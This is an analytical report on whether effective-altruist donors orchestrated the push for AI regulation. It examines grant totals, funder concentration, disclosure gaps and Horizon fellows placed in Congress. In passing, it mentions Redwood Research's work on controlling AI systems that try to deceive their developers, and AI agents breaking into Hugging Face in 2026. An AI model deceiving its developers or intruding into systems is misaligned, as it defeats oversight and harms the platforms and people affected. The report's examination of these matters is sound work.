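# Did wealthy donors orchestrate the campaign for AI regulation? The evidence and the dispute over philanthropic influence

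## What the allegation says and who is accused

Debate over whether governments should regulate artificial intelligence grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Part of it concerns existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Many nonprofits, usually called AI safety groups, do research, training or advocacy to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, and philanthropists pay for much of that work. Since 2023, journalists, investors, officials and researchers have alleged that a few wealthy donors, most with ties to the effective altruism movement, used this money to create or steer public fear of AI and so bring about regulation. The accusation extends to the groups the donors fund, to policy fellows, journalists and video makers who took grants or stipends, and to the AI company Anthropic, whose early investors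 included some of the same donors.

### Strong and weak versions

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made one of the strongest versions of the allegation. In November 2025, as Roytburg reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025), Sacks argued on X that Americans' distrust of AI was manufactured with "propaganda money" from a "Doomer Industrial Complex". ("Doomer" is a disparaging word for people who think AI may cause catastrophe.) He relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who tracks grants for work on AI risk, and on a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought that AI's benefits outweigh its harms. The poll is weak evidence for his claim because China and the United States differ in many ways besides their exposure to American philanthropy.

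Other accusers also allege intent. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who leads a rival effort to build general AI, made a similar allegation about a single event, the public resignation of Anthropic employee Jacob Coxon in September 2026. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) called the resignation part of a "well orchestrated media manipulation strategy", but granted that Coxon's fears seemed sincere.

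The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to Germany's liberal Free Democratic Party, makes a mild version of the allegation. It holds that the discussion of existential risk did not arise organically and that a well-funded network "significantly shaped" it. Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026) makes a still milder claim, that effective altruism has helped to shape and fund parts of the AI safety movement. The largest funder does not dispute this last claim. Its spokesperson told Roytburg that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage the risks of AI and realise the benefits.

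It is easy to prove the mild version of the allegation and then assert the strong one as if it had been proved too. A list of grants is enough to prove Scribner's mild version, but it does very little to establish Wang's strong one.

### Effective altruism and the main funders

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Early causes included malaria prevention and farm animal welfare. Many members later gave priority to risks from advanced AI, especially the "longtermists", who think protecting future generations from catastrophe should be among everyone's highest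 priorities. Quite a few of them also took jobs at leading AI companies, which has made the movement and the industry harder to tell apart.

Critics repeatedly name four sources of money. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former Wall Street Journal reporter, are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Weiss-Blatt ranks it as by far the largest donor in the field. Jaan Tallinn made his fortune at Skype and sits on the board of the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the March 2023 open letter that asked AI companies for a six-month pause. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a very large unconditional gift to the same institute in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried gave through a fund attached to his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, until it collapsed in November 2022.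 A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. He is still named in accusations about 2025 and 2026, although he had no money to give in those years.

Accounts of who funded the Future of Life Institute differ. In December 2023 Weiss-Blatt wrote in Techdirt's *2023* that Elon Musk supplied nearly 90% of its funds. The institute says in *Finances* that Musk provided seed money for a grant programme shortly after the institute was founded in 2014, and that Buterin is its largest donor "by far". The 90% figure could be right for one year even if it is badly wrong for the institute's whole history. The institute adds that Buterin has no part in its decisions and that Tallinn votes as one of five directors.

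### The five claims

The strong version combines five separate claims: that a few donors supply most of the money, that the recipients coordinate, that the funders hide their role, that the money caused the public's concern or the policies that followed, and that it serves the funders' commercial interests. Some of these could be true while others are false. For example, one donor could openly pay for the whole campaign without changing anyone's mind.

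Grant databases and tax returns can mostly settle whether the money is concentrated. They would support the claim if a handful of donors accounted for most of the total after regrants are removed, while large sums from governments, universities or companies would count against it. A regrant is a grant that a body makes from money another funder gave it, so including regrants would count the same dollar twice. This is a real risk because several recipients also make grants. The Future of Life Institute, for example, spent $46.2 million in 2025, of which $26.7 million went to other charities as grants.

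"Coordinated" is more ambiguous, since it can mean at least four things. Imagine a charity for a rare disease that funds a laboratory, a patient group and a lobbyist. If the three only take its money, they have a shared funder but may never have heard of one another. If the laboratory sends its results to the patient group and the lobbyist hears about them at the charity's annual dinner, they have shared information. Joint planning means they agree to publish the paper on Monday, bring patients to the legislature on Tuesday and have a draft bill ready on Wednesday. Central direction means the charity tells each of them what to do and stops the money if they refuse.

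Shared funders, shared information, joint planning and central direction can look the same from the outside. In each case, three organisations funded by one charity might warn about the same disease in the same week. The charity probably also chose grantees who already agreed with it, so their common message may only reflect how it picks them. A grant list proves that groups share a funder. Proving joint planning would require emails, common drafts or an agreed calendar, and proving central direction would require instructions or a grantee who lost money for dissenting. Most of the links Wang traces are past jobs, political donations and common funders. These establish shared funders and make shared information likely, but they do not show that a funder planned anything. There is also some disagreement among the recipients, which counts against central direction. Roytburg notes that certain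 groups close to effective altruism want a pause in AI development, while Open Philanthropy paid for technical research at the companies a pause would stop.

Whether the funders hid their role depends partly on what American law requires them to disclose. A 501(c)(3), named after a section of the tax code, is a charity. It can lobby only within limits and cannot support or oppose candidates. It must make public an annual return listing its income and grants, but unless it is a private foundation, it can withhold its donors' names. A 501(c)(4) is an advocacy group that can lobby freely and can spend on elections as long as that is not its main activity. It must also make its return public but can withhold its donors' names. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it acts independently of candidates. It must report its donors to the Federal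 Election Commission, which publishes their names.

When a super PAC receives money from a 501(c)(4), it reports the 501(c)(4) as its donor, so the people behind the gift can stay anonymous. This is a common route for dark money, political spending whose original source the public never learns. Wang says the Jobs and Democracy PAC gets most of its money from a 501(c)(4) called Public First, which in turn gets most of its money from Anthropic. The public knows about Anthropic's donation because Anthropic announced it, though Public First was not required to name its donor.

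Evidence of disguised gifts, unlabelled sponsorship or astroturfing (presenting a campaign as a spontaneous movement of ordinary people while hiding who organises and pays for it) would support the charge of concealment. Published grant lists weigh against it. Fortune (2023) described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence across Washington", but Weiss-Blatt compiled an early total of half a billion dollars largely from what effective altruist organisations had posted on their own websites. Even so, a senator may not know that a publicly listed grant pays their adviser.

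Causation is much harder to test. The claim would be supported if concern rose after the spending, among the people the funded work reached and about the dangers it described, or if a bill's text came from a funded group. Equal concern where no money was spent would undermine the claim, and so would concern about other problems. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made the latter argument in answer to Sacks, telling Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about. It also matters whether the claim is about the public or about policy, because a donor might persuade forty legislators without changing public opinion.

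The remaining charge is that the campaign benefits its funders. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which a firm or industry shapes rules for its own benefit, for example to burden smaller rivals. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a reprinted Washington Post story, reports that super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology investors allied with Trump say the "doomers" promote rules that would favour Anthropic. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, makes a similar charge against the AI firms themselves. A shareholding gives a funder a motive but doesn't show that the funder acted on it. The charge also requires a rule whose costs fall mainly on competitors, and some evidence that the funder's groups pushed for it for that reason. Support for rules that would shrink the funder's own holdings would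 be evidence against the charge, as would refusing company money, which is the Future of Life Institute's stated policy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now criticises the company, denied in the same Post story that advocates raise the alarm to help the laboratories, but he saw "a real risk" of advocates being "too cozy" with the laboratories and therefore too timid in what they propose.

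Even if true, none of the five claims would settle whether advanced AI is dangerous. Adelstein also made the point that the fact that some rich people take a risk seriously is not an argument against the risk.

### Two groups of critics who want different things

Some of the accusers want little or no new regulation of AI. They include Sacks and much of the Trump administration, which fears that the safety movement's programme would let China pull ahead. In September 2026 the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Trump told the head of the chipmaker Nvidia that the idea of an AI takeover was a hoax, as Scribner reported. Forlini sees the attacks as a way to discredit a much broader anxiety about AI before it leads to new laws.

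Others want more regulation, aimed at current harms such as bias and surveillance. A few days after the pause letter of March 2023, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter's hypothetical dangers drew attention away from exploited workers, data theft and the concentration of power. They asked for rules requiring companies to document their training data and answer for what their systems produce. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit that studies automated decisions, objects that talk of humanity's survival seems neutral but shifts attention from immediate effects to imagined catastrophes. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, compares the situation to a country that neglects the engineers who study drones hitting passenger jets and pays bloggers to worry about superintelligent dogs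 flying them.

Both groups say that rich donors distorted the debate, and people often cite them together as if they corroborated each other, but they make nearly opposite claims about the money's effect. Sacks says it produces too much regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, thinks that talk of future catastrophe helps AI companies escape regulation, and compares it with cigarette makers' calls for more research in the 1950s. If the donors did turn Congress towards long-term risks, that would fit either account, so choosing between them requires evidence about which bills advanced and which stalled.

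A few critics fit in neither group. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruism has grown too close to the AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and wants others to lead the opposition.

### Timeline

- October 2023: Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reports that Open Philanthropy funds the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.
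- 2025: OpenAI serves subpoenas on nonprofits that have criticised it.
- November 2025: Sacks blames a $1 billion network for Americans' distrust of AI.
- 2026: Humans First, which campaigns on AI among conservatives, faces the charge that it is a fake movement.
- April 2026: The Washington Post describes AI safety groups' payments to online creators; The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* is a separate attack on grants to journalists.
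- July to September 2026: Staff of rival AI companies sign a letter on the pace of AI development, which Fortune (2026) covers, and Coxon's resignation sets off what Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) calls an online panic.
- September 2026: Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, ties the next wave of safety grants to the stock market listings of AI companies.
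- October 2026: Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports on the safety side's spending in the US elections.

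## The claim of a $1 billion network and what the records show

David Sacks had been making this charge for months before he wrote about a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In June 2025 he objected on X after Barack Obama shared a New York Times article by Kevin Roose about jobs that AI might eliminate. The article reported a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Obama added little beyond a call to discuss how to get the benefits of AI and limit the harms. Sacks told Republicans that Obama's post was "part of an influence operation" to bring about global governance of AI. He wrote that the organisers were effective altruist billionaires with a long history of funding left-wing causes, and that anyone who repeated their claims uncritically might be falling for an "astroturfed campaign". Congress was then considering a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing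 almost any AI law for ten years, a provision Amodei had publicly opposed.

In November Sacks added a sum, $1 billion, and relied on Weiss-Blatt's map of hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. She had traced much of their money to a few donors and concluded that the movement was top-down, with no real grassroots. Sacks went further and, according to Roytburg, claimed that Open Philanthropy's money had bought a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. Open Philanthropy replied that technology had drastically improved human life and that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed "unprecedented risks", a view it said leaders across the political spectrum shared. It did not dispute the sum in the statement Roytburg quoted. Sacks had shared some of this worry in 2024, when he called artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that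 can do most of what people can, "a potential successor species".

The November figure is weak support for the June charge. Weiss-Blatt deliberately left out money for work on AI's effects on the labour market, so her total can't show that donors paid for warnings about jobs, the kind Obama had shared. A group funded to study extinction may also talk about unemployment, but Sacks did not tie Obama, Roose or the Times to any grant in his post.

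### How Weiss-Blatt reached her total

In her first count, published in Techdirt in December 2023, Weiss-Blatt calculated that effective altruist funders had given half a billion dollars since 2014 for work meant to reduce existential and similar risks from advanced AI. She excluded grants for work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and jobs. Her sources were the organisations' own websites and public databases of grants, such as OpenBook and Vipul Naik's Donation List. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy. The rest came from Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects.

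A later count on the same basis gave $883 million. In a post on X, reproduced in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, she then pointed out that neither count included $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. Adding that money brought the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, and she rounded the "bigger picture" to over $1 billion. By December 2024, the figure in Techdirt's *2024* (2024) was $1.6 billion. An endnote gives part of the calculation, in which a new chart of Open Philanthropy's grants raised that funder's share from $735 million to about $780 million.

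The published figures are consistent with one another. Adding Open Philanthropy's extra $45 million and the Future of Life Institute's $665 million to the $883 million gives $1.593 billion. If she reached her total this way, Open Philanthropy accounts for 49% of it, the Future of Life Institute for 42%, and everyone else for $148 million, or 9%.

The 42% figure is the weak part of the claim. Buterin's 2021 gift to the institute was in Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency, which the institute converted into $665 million with the help of Bankman-Fried's companies. Open Philanthropy's $780 million is money it granted to other organisations, most of which have presumably spent a good deal of it. Adding the two combines money one organisation received with money another gave out, so the total does not measure spending. At its 2025 rate of spending, the institute would need more than fourteen years to spend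 a gift of $665 million.

Without the gift, the total is about $928 million. It would exceed $1 billion if the institute had spent at least a ninth of the gift by the end of 2024. Sacks's figure of $1 billion was therefore about right for ten years of giving, but Weiss-Blatt's $1.6 billion is too high as a measure of money actually spent.

A smaller problem is that Open Philanthropy's part may include money that had little to do with AI. Weiss-Blatt combines three of its categories and treats them as different names for funding AI safety groups: "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", "Global Catastrophic Risks" and "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Open Philanthropy's staff use "global catastrophic risks" for pandemics as well as AI, and she does not separate out any money that went to non-AI work.

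The $1 billion total might also count regrants twice. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, reports that the Future of Life Institute gave $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that Tristan Harris co-founded. If a researcher added up the income of every group on the map, that money would count once when a donor gave it to the institute and again when the institute gave it to the Center. The researcher would record $1 million although the donor gave only $500,000. To avoid this, the researcher has to count only the first gift or subtract whatever each group passes on.

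Counting grants twice can greatly inflate the total. If the charities that received the institute's $26.7 million in grants in 2025 spent all of it, adding their spending to the institute's would give $72.9 million, 58% more than the true total of $46.2 million.

Weiss-Blatt mostly avoided double counting because she added up what funders gave, not what recipients received. She could still have counted some money twice where one funder on her list gave to another. But the smaller funders contributed at most $148 million, so double counting among them can't have inflated her total by more than about a tenth.

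The total is therefore better supported than the conclusion she draws from it. As Roytburg noted, the map includes university laboratories and blogs as well as nonprofits, and groups that use similar language do not necessarily coordinate. The grant to the Center for Humane Technology is better evidence of coordination than the map, because part of its stated purpose was "messaging cohesion within the AI X-risk [existential risk] community". A funder paid one group to help make many groups' messages more consistent, which looks like joint planning and not only a shared funder. But this is one grant, and we can't tell from its stated purpose whether the messages became more consistent.

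Weiss-Blatt also found a group that does not fit the top-down account, Stop AI, which has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. She describes it as a loose group of volunteers with no formal nonprofit and no money from the large donors. It had about four full-time members, and one of its founders had worked as a delivery driver. When someone on X asked about its finances, the group replied that it was poor. One group this small is weak evidence about the movement as a whole, but it shows that fear of extinction can lead people to become activists without grant funding.

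In 2026 the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, reported a much larger total. It said a "tight network" centred on Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. The New York Post presented this as spending by "doomers", which Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called deceptive. According to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient had given away about $7 billion in its whole history, and it is a major funder of global health and farm animal welfare. Given Coefficient's spending on those causes, the network could hardly have spent $5.9 billion on AI. The Bull Moose report put gifts to candidates, dark money groups and AI safety organisations at $611 million, about a tenth of its headline figure.

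### What the funders' own figures add up to

Funding has grown so fast that any total goes out of date within months. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which means recruiting and training people for the field. It committed $351 million in 2025 and $352 million in August 2026 alone. It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, while all the donors together had given roughly $1 billion in a decade when Sacks cited that figure a year earlier.

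These are commitments, which can run for years. A $68 million grant to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, covers three years. It gives Epoch about $23 million a year, but the full amount counts toward Coefficient's total for 2026.

An outside count gives a similar result for 2025. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for grant seekers on the effective altruism movement's forum, counted 226 relevant grants worth about $400 million in Coefficient's public database. In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger (2026) put the organisation's giving to all causes in 2025 at over $1 billion. AI therefore received roughly a third to two-fifths of the money.

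Tallinn's giving is much smaller and easier to follow. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $34.92 million from him in its 2025 round, according to its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) gives a figure of $34.33 million, of which about $29 million went to AI, $2.5 million to biosecurity, and the rest to other subjects, including fertility and mathematics. The fund has distributed roughly $150 million since 2019. Tallinn does not choose the grants alone. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve evaluators, nine of whom agreed to be named, worked in three tracks (Main, Fairness and Freedom). The evaluators could still all favour the same kind of project, but a donor who wanted to dictate the grants would have little reason to use them.

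The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists eleven funders, and its figures allow a rough estimate of how concentrated the money is. It gives a single annual amount for each of two smaller funders, and the table uses that amount for both years.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1,000 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
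| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Six smaller funders | $29 million | $63 million |
| Total | $554 million | $1,793 million |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | 56% |

The bulletin's compiler warns that many of the figures are best guesses and that some money appears in more than one row because funders give to one another. The list also leaves out the Future of Life Institute, whose $26.7 million in grants would lower Coefficient's share of philanthropic funding for 2025 to 69%. Government programmes and the AI companies' own spending on safety are missing too, so Coefficient's share of all the money spent on AI safety was smaller by an unknown amount.

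That is a very high share for one funder, and it supports the claim that the money is concentrated. The money is becoming less concentrated, however, because other funders are growing even faster than Coefficient. Longview advises wealthy donors on where to give. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Its programme also covers cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, so not all of its $250 million would meet Weiss-Blatt's definition. Even so, one of the three largest funders in 2026 is attached to a company whose allies attack the effective altruist network, which fits poorly with the idea of such a network.

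Coefficient acknowledges how much the field depends on it. When Smith asked its chief executive, Alexander Berger, whether groups such as Redwood Research would exist without philanthropy, Berger said this infrastructure "clearly would not". Redwood studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to deceive their developers. Berger argued that governments act too slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves, so philanthropists have to pay for such expertise first.

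It is harder to say how much a single group depends on Coefficient, because the share varies by year. Weiss-Blatt wrote in 2023 that Open Philanthropy supplied over 90% of the funding for the Center for AI Safety, which organised the May 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, also by a critic, puts the figure at nearly half of operating revenue between 2022 and 2023. Both figures may be correct for different periods, and either would make Open Philanthropy hard to replace. The same critic points out that even the US National Science Foundation's $10.9 million programme on AI safety was a formal partnership with Open Philanthropy, so public money is not always a separate source.

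### What the money pays for

Sacks's version of the claim is about publicity, so it matters how much of the money goes to publicity. The funders don't publish a consistent breakdown by purpose, and the estimates below are rough.

The largest grants Coefficient has announced are for technical research. It gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. It also gave Redwood more than $70 million over two years, and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman $10 million for an institute to interest other mathematicians in AI safety. These three grants total at least $240 million, roughly a quarter of what Coefficient expected to commit to AI in 2026. After AI agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the incident,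 which suggests that OpenAI did not regard Redwood's work as propaganda.

The $351 million for 2025 includes training, technical research and security, but Coefficient doesn't say how much goes to training. Weiss-Blatt objects to training more than to laboratory work. She calls recruitment at elite universities a "bait-and-switch" in which students join to help the poor or animals and end up working to prevent an AI catastrophe.

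The best available estimate of Coefficient's spending on policy research in 2025 is about $50 million. The bulletin counted $400 million in public grants that year, while Coefficient reported $351 million for technical work, security and training, and policy research is the most likely explanation for the $49 million difference. But the two counts may not cover the same grants. The bulletin's total comes from two of Coefficient's funds, one of which may pay for things other than AI, and Coefficient's figure may include grants that are not in the public database. The real amount could easily be half or twice the estimate.

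Public communication appears to account for a small share of the funding. Weiss-Blatt found that Open Philanthropy had given $7.5 million to Kurzgesagt, a popular science channel on YouTube, and $4.3 million to Rational Animations, which also makes educational videos. The total, $11.8 million over several years, is about 1.5% of the $780 million she attributes to the funder. This is a minimum, because other grants, including some to journalists, also paid for communication. But even ten times that amount would be only about 15% of the total. Some of the money was clearly meant to persuade. Rational Animations wrote that it had discussed with Open Philanthropy how a video would teach more if viewers could easily fall into an "intellectual rabbit hole" afterwards.

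Grant lists can't be used to estimate spending on lobbying, because charities often lobby through separate advocacy groups. The Bull Moose Project's $611 million figure doesn't isolate that spending either, because it combines political donations with ordinary grants to AI safety organisations.

Most of the documented money went to research and training, which counts against the idea that the donors mainly bought a publicity campaign. The publicity could still have had an effect, since a video seen by millions costs far less than a laboratory. Whether any of the money caused Americans' distrust is a separate question.

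Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and policy, has explained that it recommends grants and that others pay for them, above all Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Writing after the 2024 election, he said that Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy, but he rejected the rumour that it refused anything even slightly right of centre. His team sent proposals that did not suit Good Ventures to other donors, and he said that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for them. He thought there were too few good proposals.

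Some people within effective altruism did not find this reassuring. One argued that Good Ventures supplied so much of the money that its dislikes would discourage anyone from starting a group to work with conservatives. This critic guessed that Good Ventures accounted for at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, including for his own team, but gave no figure. Berger's letter includes one for a later year. In 2025, other donors supplied over $200 million of Coefficient's giving, which was at most a fifth of the total and more than double what they supplied in 2024. The critic's estimate may have been a little high, but the worry was reasonable, because a funder's known preferences can change what a field does even if the funder gives no instructions.

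The same critic suspected that a group that publicly criticised Moskovitz would be less likely to get a grant. That would be much closer to central direction, but the critic was guessing and gave no example of a group that had lost money this way. Muehlhauser posted a colleague's list of staff and grantees who had criticised the leading AI companies. It mistakenly included two journalists at Vox's Future Perfect, which Open Philanthropy had never funded. The mistake is some evidence against central direction, since a funder that told its grantees what to say would presumably know who they were.

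Muehlhauser also disagreed with those who think public argument matters most. He thinks that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like current conditions, everyone will probably die or lose control of their future. He stressed that his colleagues have no single position on this, and he encouraged people who share his view to argue for it loudly. But he credited most of the concrete progress on the worst risks, such as export controls on chips and the draft European code of practice for general-purpose AI, to "dozens of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". This suggests that the publicity campaign Sacks alleged mattered less to the funder than he supposed, though it does not answer critics who object to quiet influence on officials.

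### Where disclosure stops

Much of the available information about this money comes from funders who chose to publish it. Coefficient's public database is incomplete, and the *AI safety funder bulletin* could not determine how much Coefficient had given to AI safety through unlisted grants. Funders also do not always name the organisation that receives the money. In a copy of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant list at Longterm Wiki, a $79,000 grant to a project of the Agent Foundations Field Network goes to a charity called Ashgro. Ashgro seems to act as a fiscal sponsor, a charity that takes in money and keeps the accounts for projects that are not charities. Someone looking for the project's own tax return might not find one, and someone combining the fund's list with Ashgro's return could count the $79,000 twice.

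Donations are harder to trace when they pass through donor-advised funds. A donor gives money or shares to a charity that runs such a fund, takes the tax deduction at once, and later suggests where the money should go. If an employee of an AI company put $10 million of shares into one of these funds and two years later suggested a grant to a training programme, the charity's tax return would list the programme among thousands of other recipients. The programme's return would show the income without publicly naming who gave it, so neither return would connect the $10 million to the employee. This matters more as employees of AI companies become rich and start giving.

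Longview, an adviser, directs most money by recommending grants that its clients then make, so its own tax return would also omit most of what it influences. The bulletin took its 2025 figure for Longview from a staff member's post. A running total on Longview's website had risen from $89 million to $266 million in six months, and the bulletin doubled that increase to get its 2026 figure.

Some wealthy families give through a limited liability company instead of a foundation. Such a company gets fewer tax advantages but does not have to publish a list of its grants, so outsiders learn only what it or its recipients choose to announce. A foundation must list a gift to a 501(c)(4) advocacy group on its own tax return, but an individual does not have to disclose one.

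Even the information the law requires arrives late. A charity whose financial year ends in December must file its Form 990 tax return by the following May, and can get an extension to November. A group that received part of Coefficient's $352 million in August 2026 may therefore not have to report the income until November 2027. Campaigns can end and bills can pass or fail before then, which is one reason journalists rely on the funders' own announcements.

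Most of these gaps make the known totals too low, but they could make funding look either more or less concentrated than it is. If other donors gave an untraced $100 million in 2025, Coefficient's share would fall from 72% to 61%, while unlisted grants by Coefficient would raise it. People in the field face the same uncertainty. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes an attempt that spring to list every organisation working on AI safety, with its staff and yearly spending. The researchers spent several weeks searching, almost entirely in public information, and had to estimate missing figures.

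## Funded fellows, think tanks and lobbyists in Washington, 2023 and 2024

The first detailed version of the allegation came in October 2023, when Brendan Bordelon, who covers the technology industry's lobbying for Politico, reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen fellows to work on AI in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. In December 2023 he reported on the RAND Corporation's part in President Biden's executive order on AI, and in February 2024 on the first lobbyists for two AI safety groups. Politico is a commercial outlet owned by the German publisher Axel Springer.

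A dozen fellows is a small number in a Congress that employs thousands of people, but several worked for the senators with the most influence on AI. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, listed the offices Bordelon had named. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was running an inquiry into how to regulate AI, and each of his three chief allies on the subject (Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young) had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Others worked for the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and for two congressional committees helping to write AI rules.

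Bordelon's article alleged that the fellows had access, and it also tied them to a network that was "pushing Washington to focus on the technology's long-term risks". Critics feared that this focus would crowd out rules on present harms.

### How Horizon selects, pays and places a fellow

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit then about a year old, placed the fellows. Open Philanthropy had previously run a technology policy fellowship under its own name, with $2.87 million for the 2022 class. The Chronicle of Philanthropy identified Open Philanthropy as Horizon's initial funder, and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* puts the seed money at $2.9 million. The Examiner is a conservative outlet owned by the billionaire Philip Anschutz.

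Horizon now has other donors. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, records $30.1 million from eleven funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave $11.8 million (39%). Another $14 million (47%) came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which both run donor-advised funds. The filings don't identify the donors behind that $14 million, who could include Moskovitz and Tuna, so 39% is a minimum for their share.

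Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's call for its 2027 class, which describes each step of the process. The details may have differed in 2023.

1. An applicant answers written questions, gives interviews and references, and does a short paid work test.
2. From January to March the successful applicants train part-time and online. They learn how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work on technology policy.
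3. In April and May each fellow decides which offices to approach. Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and prepares the fellow for interviews. Nearly all fellows find a place, and most get more than one offer.
4. Work usually begins in the summer. Most fellows serve for a year and can seek a second term. Horizon pays the salary, currently $130,000 for an ordinary fellow and at least $190,000 for a senior one, plus a $17,000 stipend in place of benefits.
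5. The host office directs and supervises the work.

Horizon therefore has a good deal of control over who applies to a Senate office, but little formal control over their work there. Any influence would come mainly from how it selects and trains fellows. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions and that its fellows "span the ideological spectrum, as do our many donors". It also says it doesn't screen applicants for their views. By autumn 2025 it had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. A person close to the institute said some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism, and a few had published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments or against heavy regulation of AI.

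All this counts against central direction. It does less to answer a milder worry, that a donor can get Congress to pay attention to advanced AI by paying for staff who specialize in it, whatever their opinions. The effect can outlast the fellowship, since Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni went on to full-time jobs in policy and government.

### Ethics rules and disclosure

Lazzaro and the Examiner both say the whole arrangement rests on the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets outside institutions lend staff to the government. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) gives a different basis for the House of Representatives. House rules forbid members to supplement their office budgets with private money, and in 1977 an ethics committee decided that free labour from a private source counts as such a supplement. It made an exception for fellowships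 that mainly educate the fellow and do not give "undue advantage to special interest groups".

Because of that exception, an office should not give a fellow any duties that would directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor. The manual's example is a scientist who takes a year's leave on full pay from a pharmaceutical company to work for the Science Committee. The committee may accept her as long as she avoids legislation that would directly benefit the company.

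This rule is hard to apply to Horizon. Horizon sells nothing, and no AI bill would obviously enrich it. Its largest known donor cares how Congress regulates AI, but the rule covers the sponsor and anyone else with whom the fellow is affiliated, and it is unclear whether that includes a sponsor's donor. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Examiner that the arrangement was a conflict of interest because the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". That description is too strong, since Horizon, not an AI company, paid the fellows. His objection would still have some force if applied to donors instead of the industry.

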